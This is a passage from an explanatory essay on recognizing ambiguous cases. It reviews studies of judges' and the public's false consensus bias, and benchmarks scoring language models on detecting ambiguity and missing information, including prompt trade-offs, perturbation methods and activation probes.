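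Participants answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", and then estimated how many of 100 people would give the same answer. Half read a version in which "yes" meant the insurer had to pay, and half read one in which "yes" meant it didn't. Which version they read made no significant difference, so sympathy for one side probably doesn't explain the results. Solan and colleagues also asked 64 state and federal judges at a conference the same questions, using only the version in which "yes" meant the insurer didn't have to pay.

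In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of the group who gave that answer. The second is the share that those people expected, on average, to agree with them.

| Group and question | "Yes" | "No" | "Can't decide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, pollution | 45% / 61% | 42% / 63% | 13% / 38% |
| Public, earth movement | 40% / 67% | 40% / 63% | 20% / 37% |
| Judges, pollution | 12% / 70% | 61% / 69% | 27% / 77% |
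| Judges, earth movement | 23% / 71% | 71% / 73% | 6% / 79% |

Members of the public overestimated agreement with their own answer by 19 points on the pollution question and 24 on the earth movement question. Psychologists call this *false consensus bias*. The judges' average errors on the same two questions were 26 and 15 points. Four of the 33 judges who considered the pollution story thought pollution had caused the illness, and those four expected about 70% of judges to agree with them.

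Few people treated these cases as too hard to decide. Only 20 of the 120 members of the public and 11 of the 64 judges chose "can't decide", even though the other members of the public were almost evenly split. The nine judges who were undecided on the pollution question expected 77% of judges to be undecided too, so even those who found the case hard overestimated how many others did.

A more generous interpretation is that people did notice the disagreement. Someone who expects 63 out of 100 people to agree with them also expects 37 not to. If those 37 all gave the opposite answer, the disagreement score that Dong and colleagues use would be 0.93, close to its maximum of 1. On average, then, people seem to have recognized that there were two sides and mainly misjudged which had more support. But individuals varied a lot, and some may have expected nearly everyone to agree with them.

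Sensible guessing may also explain part of the overestimate. Suppose someone considers every possible split of answers to a yes-or-no question equally likely. Once they count their own answer as evidence, they should expect two thirds of people to agree with them, rather than half. The people in the park guessed close to that. Across a wide variety of questions, this method might be about right on average. It failed here because Solan and colleagues had chosen questions on which courts disagreed, and people didn't adjust for that. To recognize a hard case, they would have needed to notice that these questions were unusual.

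### A larger test, with clear cases included

To test whether people notice unusual questions, researchers have to include ordinary ones too. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) did this in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, with 1,380 people recruited online. They wrote 46 sets of insurance stories, each with three versions. One policy, for example, covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the version meant to be clearly covered, the wind damages a roof directly. In the version meant to be clearly not covered, the owner is working on the roof in a strong wind when a ringing phone startles him, and he drops his toolbox. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a lake into the house. Each participant read one story of each kind, each from a different set.

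On the controversial stories, people overestimated how many others agreed with them by 15 points on average. Their estimates rose by only about 2 points for every 10-point increase in actual agreement, so they give only a little information about which cases are contested. This weakens the generous interpretation of the earlier results, because someone who expects roughly a third of people to disagree about almost everything hasn't recognized that a particular case is hard.

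People also erred in both directions. On some stories where nearly everyone gave the same answer, they slightly underestimated the agreement. A gatekeeper who escalated cases based on these estimates could escalate some clear cases and miss some borderline ones.

Waldon and colleagues seem to have marked some contested cases as clear, even though they wrote the stories and had plenty of time to think about them. They expected nearly everyone to answer "yes" to the clearly covered stories and "no" to the clearly uncovered ones, but the figures were 89% and 72%. In a few sets, including one about identity theft, people gave much the same mix of answers to all three versions. Some participants may have wanted the policyholder to be paid, but Waldon and colleagues also suspect that they themselves had a false consensus bias.

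### Asking other people instead

Solan and colleagues conclude that disagreement between judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence. They recommend that judges take conflicting decisions by other courts seriously, and that judges on an appeals panel pay attention when their colleagues read a text differently. Other people can supply the second reading, as when a second gatekeeper says he would have let in someone the first turned away.

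In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) go further and propose that courts settle disputes about what a contract means by running large surveys and adopting the meaning most respondents support. In a shorter account, *Interpreting a Contract*, they and colleagues add that a term counts as ambiguous if no meaning has a clear majority. Such a survey would have identified both of Solan and colleagues' stories as hard cases for the public, without asking anyone to guess what other people thought.

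Surveying people about every vehicle that arrives at a park gate would be too slow and expensive, but a town could use surveys to find the kinds of case that divide people and give the gatekeeper a list. Surveys can also miss hard cases. If 85% of people thought the rule kept out a war memorial truck, the case would look easy in a survey, even if a good lawyer could defend the minority's view.

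## Language models scored on both noticing and resolving ambiguity

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of clear and unclear items, then repeat the test with one sentence of the instructions changed. Several teams have scored models this way on noticing the unclear items and on answering the clear ones. Most of these models date from 2023 to 2025 and are weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistakes the models made.

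### Pronouns with one likely meaning or two

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used 1,930 short English sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In 962 of them, the wording favors one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", where "he" is probably Matthew. The other 968 favor neither person. If a woman texts her friend Amanda "because she is moving abroad soon", either could be moving.

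Shore and colleagues first gave each sentence, with a plain question such as "Who wanted to ask a question?", to two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. They then tried five prompts that invited the answer "Ambiguous". They tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, on two of those five prompts. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of ambiguous sentences the model recognized as ambiguous, and the second is the share of clear sentences it answered correctly.

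| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% / 88% | 4% / 90% | not tested |
| Answer "Ambiguous" if you find the question ambiguous | 83% / 42% | 6% / 86% | 73% / 42% |
| Stop to consider whether there is enough context | 90% / 37% | 44% / 61% | 84% / 36% |
| Do you have any doubt? | 80% / 35% | 4% / 85% | not tested |
| Think step by step | 93% / 17% | 75% / 43% | not tested |
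| Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved? | 99.6% / 5% | 25% / 64% | not tested |

The last prompt is worded as if the sentence is ambiguous. With it, GPT-4o noticed nearly every ambiguous sentence but answered almost none of the clear ones. o3 still showed this trade-off despite its extra reasoning, and it scored slightly worse than GPT-4o on both measures with each of the two prompts given to both models.

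Telling GPT-4o that it could answer "Ambiguous" raised its detection rate by 60 points, but the same instruction raised Llama's by only 2. A developer with a good instruction for one model would therefore have to test it again on the next.

### Better sorting or a lower threshold

A model can get a high detection score by accurately telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones, or just by labeling sentences "Ambiguous" more readily.

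GPT-4o flagged ambiguous sentences better than chance. With the prompt that led it to notice 83% of them, it answered 42% of the clear sentences correctly. If it had instead written "Ambiguous" on a random 83% of all sentences and kept its 88% accuracy on the clear ones it answered, it would still have noticed 83% of the ambiguous sentences but answered only about 15% of the clear ones correctly.

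Switching from that prompt to the "wait" prompt, by contrast, raised GPT-4o's detection of ambiguous sentences by 16 points but lowered the share of clear sentences it answered by 37 points. That is roughly what would happen if GPT-4o had only lowered its threshold for calling a sentence ambiguous. For Llama, switching from the plain question to the "wait" prompt raised detection by 21 points and lowered its score on clear sentences by 27, so it may not have become any better at telling the two kinds apart.

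GPT-4o's accuracy of 83% on ambiguous sentences and 42% on clear ones would be poor for a working system. If 50 of 1,000 cases were ambiguous, it would catch about 42 of them but could also flag as many as 552 clear ones. There would be fewer false alarms if some of its errors on clear sentences came from giving the wrong name instead of flagging ambiguity.

A prompt that makes a model cautious about pronouns may not make it cautious about anything else. On 62 pairs of items from AmbiEnt, a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, GPT-4o noticed 0% of the ambiguities with one of the two prompts also given to o3, and 21% with the other.

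### The comparison with people

People seem to avoid the trade-off. In answers the dataset's creators collected, they noticed 78% of the ambiguous sentences and gave the expected answer to 77% of the clear ones.

However, the human participants answered on a five-point scale that ran from "definitely" one person, through "probably" and "mostly ambiguous", to "definitely" the other. Shore and colleagues counted an answer such as "probably Matthew" as correct if the sentence was clear and as noticing the ambiguity if it wasn't. Someone who always answered "probably" and named the likelier person would therefore have scored perfectly on both kinds of sentence. The prompts that let models answer "Ambiguous" did not include a "probably" option.

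A gatekeeper has to either open the gate or keep it closed, so "probably" isn't a usable answer. If only "definitely" counts as an answer and anything else counts as flagging ambiguity, people answered just 51% of the clear sentences correctly and flagged 78% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o scored 37% and 90% when the prompt told it to stop and consider the context, so it was more cautious than people but not obviously worse at telling clear sentences from ambiguous ones.

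The models did worse than people when Shore and colleagues gave them the same five options. People chose "mostly ambiguous" much more often for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. GPT-4o's answers differed only slightly between the two kinds of sentence, and Llama's hardly differed at all.

People also agreed with each other less when a sentence was ambiguous. Everyone who judged a sentence picked the same option for 22% of the clear sentences and 9% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o, which answered each sentence three times, gave the same answer every time for 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. Its consistency therefore revealed little about which sentences were ambiguous, though agreement between different people is not quite the same as one model's agreement with itself.

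An irrelevant detail, whether a sentence was about men or women, affected GPT-4o more than it affected people. GPT-4o confidently gave the right answer for 52% of the clear sentences about men but only 35% of those about women, compared with 53% and 49% for people.

The labels are open to dispute too. Shore and colleagues acknowledge that the "unambiguous" sentences are still somewhat ambiguous. For example, Matthew may have emailed Joshua because Joshua had been trying to reach him with a question. For sentences about giving or sending something, people chose the expected person only 67% of the time. So some of the models' false alarms may have been correct.

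### Ambiguous programming exercises

Yang and colleagues used their definition of an ambiguous requirement to build Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 short programming exercises. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each exercise four times, adding a different kind of ambiguity each time. One rewritten exercise asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by dropping the repeats, or 1, 3, 5 by dropping every number that appears more than once. People spent over 246 hours checking all the ambiguous versions of 328 exercises, half from the HumanEval collection and half from BigCodeBench. They did not check the other 976 exercises one by one.

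Five models from 2023 and 2024 then read the original and ambiguous versions and reported whether each was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of ambiguous versions that a model flagged, and *precision*, the share of its flags that were on ambiguous versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 had a recall of at least 94% for every kind of ambiguity, but its precision was at most 51.3%. A program that flagged everything would have had 100% recall and 50% precision, because each set of ambiguous versions came with an equal number of originals.

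With equal numbers of both, recall and precision also show how often a model flagged the originals:

false alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For example, GPT-4 noticed 85.4% of the HumanEval exercises from which DeepSeek-V3 had removed a detail, with a precision of 57.1%, so its false alarm rate was about 64%. The table applies the formula to the exercises that people had checked, with recall averaged over the four kinds of ambiguity.

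| Model | HumanEval: ambiguous versions flagged | HumanEval: originals flagged | BigCodeBench: ambiguous versions flagged | BigCodeBench: originals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 87% | 82% | 89% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 63% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 64% | 83% | 88% |
| CodeLlama | 32% | 29% | 34% | 49% |

Claude 3.5 flagged nearly everything and CodeLlama flagged much less, but neither could separate the ambiguous versions from the originals. On the BigCodeBench exercises, GPT-4 and CodeLlama flagged the originals more often than the ambiguous versions. Qwen-2.5-Coder did best, flagging the ambiguous versions of the same exercises 18 points more often than the originals.

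Yang and colleagues also checked whether a model that flagged an ambiguous version knew what was wrong with it. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference answer and assigned it to one of four levels:

- *Unaware*: the model doesn't notice any ambiguity.
- *Detection*: it reports an ambiguity but doesn't identify the source.
- *Localization*: it identifies the ambiguous words.
- *Tackling*: it gives plausible interpretations or suggests ways to clarify the request.

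A response counts only at the highest level it reaches, so a low localization score can be misleading. On one set of ambiguous BigCodeBench exercises, Claude 3.5 scored only 6% for localization but reached the tackling level on another 61%, so it found the source of the ambiguity in about two thirds of them. On BigCodeBench exercises with ambiguous grammar, it flagged 98% but found the source in 25%.

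That difference matters for escalation because the person who receives a case has to start from the beginning if the system reports only that a rule is unclear, whereas a system that points to two readings has already done much of the analysis. A model can't get this credit just by flagging everything, because it has to find the particular ambiguity that DeepSeek-V3 added.

### Whether the original exercises were clear

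Some of the false alarms in Orchid may have been justified. Before DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the exercises, a program had removed their sample inputs and outputs, which often resolve ambiguities in the wording. The people who checked the exercises compared each ambiguous version with its original, but their criteria did not include whether the original was clear.

Different models often wrote programs that behaved differently for the same original problem. On HumanEval, 31% of program pairs gave different results on at least one test for the original problems, compared with 36% for the ambiguous versions. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 51% and 57%. Many of these differences must be ordinary programming errors, and the small increases suggest that the added ambiguity was not the main reason the programs differed.

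Some of the "ambiguous" versions, however, look clear. One asks for the product of the digits of a number. The original asked for the product of only the odd digits, so the expected answer for 3526 was 15, while multiplying all the digits gives 180. If a model called this request clear, Yang and colleagues would count that as a miss, even though hardly anyone would take "the digits" to mean "the odd digits".

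### Problems with one missing fact

Logic and arithmetic problems avoid such disputes, because a computer can prove whether the given facts settle the answer. For *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) wrote problems that each lacked one fact and asked models to choose the question that would supply it. A typical logic problem describes an imaginary person named Alice with rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". The model has to work out which of her unknown traits would settle whether she has some other trait.

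In tests between June 2024 and March 2025, the best model chose a correct question for 50% of the logic problems and 47% of the block-stacking problems, some of which had nothing missing. On school math, the best models scored over 90%.

To test whether the models simply found the problems too hard, Li and colleagues looked only at problems that a model could solve in at least one version with the missing fact restored. On the logic problems, the model's choice of question barely improved. But the logic answers were only true or false, and one correct answer was enough to keep a problem, so a model that guessed would have kept many. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, kept 1,101 of 1,150 problems but chose the right question for about 0.1% of them.

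In a separate test, Li and colleagues mixed in problems with nothing missing and told the models to answer "not sure" if a fact was missing. About 42% of the block-stacking problems lacked a fact. Without examples or a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each answered "not sure" to fewer than 5% of them. These models flagged too few problems, unlike those that flagged nearly every programming exercise.

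Li and colleagues summarized performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that always answers "not sure" has 100% recall and, if 42% of the problems lack a fact, 42% precision, which gives an F1 score of 59%. The best F1 score on the logic problems was 62%, barely better than that. On math problems written as equations, the best score was 97%, so some models could reliably recognize an incomplete problem, but only when the problem was simple.

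The ability to notice that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to identify that fact, at about 0.1 for logic and block stacking and a little under 0.3 for math.

### Problems with several missing facts

In 2026, Huang and colleagues extended QuestBench to problems with up to four missing facts, in a benchmark called MT-InfoSeek. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 600 logic problems, they asked the models how many facts were missing, with zero as a possible answer. On average, the models chose zero for only 0.6% of the problems.

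All 600 problems lacked at least one fact, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and recognition may be less accurate than the nearly perfect result suggests.

The models were much worse at working out how many facts were missing, and which ones. GPT-5 gave the right number for 94% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 26% with three. Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download and run, solved every logic problem once it had the missing facts. But when it had to name what was missing from problems that lacked one fact, and could choose up to four, it chose the right fact and nothing else in only 30% of them. Its choices included the right fact in 59%. When told that only one fact was missing, it chose the right one in 47%.

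The other open-weight models also solved at least 80% of the logic problems when Huang and colleagues supplied the missing facts. Compared with QuestBench's filter, this is stronger evidence that a model can be good at solving clear problems but bad at finding out what an incomplete one lacks.

The models' written reasoning shows a similar split. A model was more likely to get all the facts it needed when more of the facts it considered asking about were ones it needed. Remarks such as "need more information" at the start of a conversation did not predict this.

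### Knowing when there is enough information

MT-InfoSeek's main test does contain something like a clear case. The model asks for one fact at a time and decides when to answer. In a successful conversation, the facts it has gathered eventually settle the answer, and a model that recognizes that the problem has become clear can stop asking.

The table shows how several models did on logic problems with three missing facts.

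| Model | Never had enough facts | Answered as soon as it had enough | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning effort) | 9.7% | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 24.2% | 9.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |

GPT-5 almost always got enough facts but usually kept asking for more, while Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished without getting enough. No model that Huang and colleagues tested on these problems answered at the right moment in more than 14% of conversations. GPT-5's habit is safer if asking another question is little trouble, and some of its extra questions may have been a way of checking its reasoning.

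A model's caution can also depend on the subject. On problems about how genes switch each other on and off, with four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro got enough facts to predict the final state 91% of the time and GPT-5 only 63%.

Huang and colleagues made some models more cautious by changing the procedure. Their usual instructions included a reminder that the given facts might not be enough. Without it, the share of logic-problem conversations in which the small model Qwen3-4B got enough facts fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini was almost unaffected. When they rejected any answer that came before the third question, the share of conversations in which Qwen3-30B got enough facts rose from 28% to 53%. The model had been able to find more of the missing facts but had been stopping too soon.

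Final answers alone would hide many of these failures. Gemini 3 Flash had enough facts in about 41% of the conversations in the table but gave the right answer in 68%. The questions had only two possible answers, so a guess was right about half the time.

Arithmetic was an exception. Across nearly 3,500 problems, each missing one to four quantities, GPT-5-mini got everything it needed at least 99.8% of the time and almost never asked for more. The equations show which quantities the answer depends on, so a model can work backward from the answer and list the ones it lacks. A gatekeeper could be similarly reliable with a rule that admitted any truck with a permit number and a delivery date, but "No vehicles in the park" doesn't list the facts needed to apply it.

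### What the tests count as resolving

These results show that a model can handle clear cases well and still be bad at telling them from unclear ones. That is a serious problem for any system meant to decide the clear cases and escalate the rest. The results don't show whether recognizing ambiguity is harder than resolving it, because none of the tests required a model to settle a case like the ambulance one and justify the result.

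Shore and colleagues gave models credit for naming a person only when the sentence was meant to be clear. In QuestBench and MT-InfoSeek, the model lacks facts that exist and would settle the answer, whereas more facts would not settle the ambulance case.

Orchid tests models on both recognizing ambiguous requests and writing programs for those same requests. A program passes if it does what the original exercise asked, so resolving the ambiguity means guessing what the writer meant. DeepSeek-V3 passed 81% of the original HumanEval exercises on its first attempt, and between 70% and 79% of the ambiguous versions, depending on the kind of ambiguity. It usually guessed correctly, though it was poor at telling the ambiguous versions from the originals.

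This is some evidence that guessing what a writer meant can be easier than telling whether the writer was clear. However, HumanEval dates from 2021, so its exercises may have been in the models' training data. Other results were much worse. GPT-4's score on the BigCodeBench exercises fell from 45% to between 15% and 17%. It fell by almost the same amount for all four kinds of ambiguity, and no other model's score fell nearly as much on those exercises, so something besides ambiguity may have contributed.

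The tests also penalize some good decisions. Multiplying all the digits of 3526 is a sensible reading of the request, but a model that does this fails because the writer wanted only the odd digits and didn't say so.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested something closer to escalation with four newer models: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models looked for ambiguities in 30 business scenarios, human experts resolved those the models found, and the models then gave advice. Resolving the ambiguities improved the advice on everything from daily operations to long-term strategy, especially how well it followed the scenario's constraints.

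The models differed in how well they detected ambiguity, and the experts could resolve only the ambiguities a model had flagged. Advice can improve even when a model raises many false alarms, because an expert can answer an unnecessary question without making the advice worse.

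## Whether noticing ambiguity requires working out the possible readings

A gatekeeper might feel uneasy about the ambulance without being able to state the rule's possible readings. If that feeling were reliable, recognizing a hard case would take much less work than the counterargument claims, because the gatekeeper wouldn't have to work out the readings first. Researchers can test this on language models by checking separately whether a model flags an ambiguous sentence, whether it can write out the readings, and whether its internal calculations change when it reads such a sentence.

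### Writing out readings and judging them

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. "John and Anna are not a couple" contradicts "John and Anna are married" if they are married to each other, but not if each has a different spouse. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous in this way, and each of these comes with rewrites that remove the ambiguity, one for each verdict the pair allows.

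The researchers defined ambiguity by its effect on the verdict, so they didn't have to list every reading, which can be impractical. They mention a collection of sentences in which 5% have at least 650,000 possible analyses. But there are only three possible verdicts, so one reading for each is enough.

Finding even those readings took work. For most of the pairs, two linguistics students wrote them out separately, and one of the researchers then combined their answers, sometimes adding a reading that both had missed. Crowdworkers later recognized the readings easily, accepting 97% of the genuine ones as possible, compared with 47% of the similar sentences that Liu and colleagues included as decoys.

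GPT-4, then the newest model, did badly at both tasks. Liu and colleagues told it that a pair was ambiguous, showed it four worked examples and asked for the readings. Crowdworkers rated its answers correct for 32% of the pairs, against 90% for the dataset's own readings. In the other task, it marked statements such as "this may mean" and "this can only mean" true or false for a given reading. It was right 63% of the time, and guessing would have scored 50%. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it marked as true both that the sentence might mean either one and that the sentence could *only* mean each of them.

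A third test didn't require models to say anything about ambiguity. Liu and colleagues had a model continue each reading 100 times, then measured how much less probable those continuations became after the original ambiguous sentence. They did the same with a decoy with one noun swapped, such as "library" for "school". A model passed if the continuations of every genuine reading lost less probability than those of the decoy. FLAN-T5, which hadn't produced a single correct set of readings, passed on 81% of the sentences, compared with 33% for guessing. This suggests that a model's predictions can allow for several readings even if it can't write them out. The evidence is modest, because changing a noun may change the topic enough to make the decoy easy to rule out.

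These three tests used only ambiguous sentences, so they couldn't show how often a model mistakes a clear sentence for an ambiguous one. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models to output every verdict a pair allowed, without writing out the readings, and tested them on both ambiguous and clear pairs. The best model gave exactly the right verdicts for 44% of the pairs, compared with 14% for guessing.

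Later models have not clearly improved. GPT-4o missed most of the ambiguities in the small AmbiEnt sample that Shore and colleagues used. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families on 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases. When the models had to answer yes or no, they correctly classified 43% to 63% of them as ambiguous or clear. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%. Step-by-step reasoning made most models less biased toward one answer, but the task remained hard for them.

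The written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B, shows how it missed ambiguity. For a phrase that can mean either "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener", the model found only the first reading and called the phrase clear. For another, which can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", it wrote down both readings, decided that the first was more natural, and called the phrase clear too. Sometimes it picked out the ambiguous sentence for a bad reason, such as a missing subject.

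A model can find both readings of a sentence and still miss the ambiguity if it doesn't accept the less natural reading as reasonable. It can also correctly label a sentence ambiguous without finding the readings that make it so.

### Detecting ambiguity before choosing a reading

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that working out a reading can get in the way of detection. A common method has a model rephrase a question several times and answer each version, then treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. But the model has to understand a question to rephrase it, and if the question is ambiguous, it may settle on one reading. If someone asks "When did the team win the championship?" and the model rephrases this as three questions about the same basketball team, the answers will agree and the question will look clear.

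Chen and colleagues instead make small edits to the question without considering its meaning. One version of their method uses 11 fixed rules, which swap a word for a synonym from a lexical database, expand "who's" to "who is", put "Hey so" at the front, or change "who" to "which person". One rule turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?", which is not a sensible way to rephrase the question. The other version uses the model's internals to find the words that most affect its output, then masks, deletes or replaces them.

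The model answers both the original question and the edited ones. A second model estimates how much each pair of answers agrees, and a formula turns these estimates into a score that roughly counts the distinct answers. The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split into two groups with nothing in common.

Chen and colleagues measured detection by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, two about texts and two about images. The models have 3 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so they are small by current standards.

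| Models | Asking the model directly | Comparing answers to the unedited question | Fixed-rule edits | Edits to influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (3 and 4 billion) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama and InternVL (8 billion) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The new methods did better on average but are still weak detectors. At 0.64, a clear question outscores an ambiguous one more than a third of the time. Some of their advantage over asking directly came from how bluntly the direct question was worded. Telling the model to work out whether the question was ambiguous before responding closed a little over half the gap for the two groups of smaller models.

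The better evidence for Chen and colleagues' argument comes from tests that reintroduced rephrasing by a model. On one set of image questions, replacing the edits with a model's paraphrases lowered the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.64, about the same as with no rephrasing. When they gave the fixed rules to a language model as instructions, instead of having a simple program apply them, detection got worse on all four sets of questions, though only by 0.01 to 0.04.

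Liu and colleagues had instead used the same property of paraphrases to detect ambiguity. They had a model paraphrase political claims, then used one of their trained models to judge whether each paraphrase followed from the original claim. A paraphrase that keeps only one reading of a claim follows from the claim on that reading but may not on another, so the trained model should give more than one verdict. This can work even if every paraphrase keeps the same reading, because each one is compared with the original. The method caught 89% of the claims that fact-checkers had described as ambiguous. But only 12% of the claims it flagged were among these, although some of the others contained ambiguities that the fact-checkers hadn't mentioned.

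Choosing a reading therefore doesn't have to ruin detection, but it does when the detector only compares the paraphrases with each other and no longer uses the original question.

### Whether divergent answers are readings in disguise

Chen and colleagues edit questions without regard to meaning, but the model still has to interpret each question to answer it. They say the method works because different edits "nudge the model toward different readings". If so, the method still models the readings, but it samples them indirectly through the answers they produce, so nobody has to write them down.

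The method's misses fit this explanation. On one set of image questions, the fixed rules caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the 164 misses, 154 were questions that referred to something in the picture without making clear what. For 69 of these, the model gave at most two distinct answers across all the edits. If a model always picks the most prominent object, its answers won't show that the question could be about another one.

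Adding more edits helps only up to a point. On one set of text questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 with one rule to 0.63 with nine, and two more rules did not raise it further, as one would expect if the edits tend to miss the same cases.

The false alarms show the opposite problem. Of the 46, 22 were counting questions, for which answers can differ simply because the model miscounts.

Mo and colleagues found that one reading of an ambiguous phrase can be entirely absent from a model's answers. They had models translate Chinese sentences into English, 50 times each. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%. But the version trained to follow instructions chose the first every time, and the instruction-trained 14-billion-parameter model chose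 the second every time.

Each of these two chatbots appears certain when tested alone, but comparing them immediately reveals the ambiguity. The models' translations generally varied more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones, but training the models to follow instructions reduced this difference.

### Writing one reading to look for ambiguity

Some methods generate a reading on purpose. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, had a model add details to a question and checked whether this made the model less uncertain. For example, it rewrote "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's novel. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its predictions for the next word over many possibilities. If H(x) is the average entropy over the words of the original question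 and H(x′) is the average for the rewritten one, then

information gain = H(x) − H(x′).

If the gain is above a chosen threshold, the method treats the question as ambiguous. It needs only one written reading, because a large drop in uncertainty suggests that the original question left other possibilities open. However, the words of a longer, more detailed question may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

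The model also needs information about the other possibilities. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about a "national championship". A model that has information about championships in several sports can treat the question as ambiguous, but one that has information about only one will treat it as clear. They call ambiguity that depends on the model's information *perceived ambiguity*.

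Kim and colleagues used the measure to choose examples for training models to ask for clarification. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on 3,088 examples chosen this way got an F1 score of 76% for detecting ambiguous trivia questions, compared with 71% when trained on all 10,036 available examples with human labels. But the model got 75% when trained on a set of 3,088 whose ambiguous examples were chosen by its uncertainty about its answers, without any rewriting. Writing a reading helped more with questions that depend on a date, where the score was 42% with it and 35% without it.

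### Signals inside a model before it answers

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a question's ambiguity could be detected in them before the model wrote anything, that would be the best evidence that recognizing ambiguity doesn't require spelling out the readings. Researchers test for this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations.

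In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. A probe that used only one to three of the thousands of values in a layer did nearly as well, and the signal appeared within the first few layers.

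The signal also affected what the models did. On one dataset, adjusting three values made the Llama model decline or ask for clarification 52% of the time on questions it had always answered directly. For the other two models, adjusting a single value did this in 13% and 18% of cases.

But Zhang and colleagues' clear questions were more detailed versions of the ambiguous ones. "Who was the president in 1989?" counted as ambiguous, and adding "in Russia" made it count as clear. A probe could do well by detecting length or a place name, and such cues would be available in the earliest layers. They also tried their smallest probes on 1,000 mostly clear trivia questions and got few false alarms, but trivia questions tend to be detailed too.

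*Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect vague medical questions. The probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and almost 1, compared with 0.44 to 0.83 for asking the models how confident they were. But a language model had written the vague questions by rewriting clear ones from medical question sets, so here too the probes may have learned to recognize the style of the rewrites. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) made its test harder by changing word order and replacing words with synonyms. Its probes were sometimes more than 90% accurate, while asking the models directly was unreliable.

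Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested six current models on several kinds of question that were unanswerable from the information given. To check for surface cues, they trained a second classifier only on which words each text contained. In one set of math problems and one set of questions about passages, the answerable and unanswerable items were nearly identical. The word-based classifier did no better than chance on these two sets, but the probes still worked, so the probes there must have used more than vocabulary.

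A probe trained on one set of math problems also worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97, and the results for passages were similar. Transfer between math and passages ranged from excellent to worse than chance, depending on the model and the layer.

The probes then failed in conversations where a user revealed the facts one message at a time. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, a probe trained on single questions indicated that there was enough information one or two messages too early. Probes trained on conversations did much better, but the word-based classifier matched them when Kamiński and colleagues compared only messages at the same point in a conversation.

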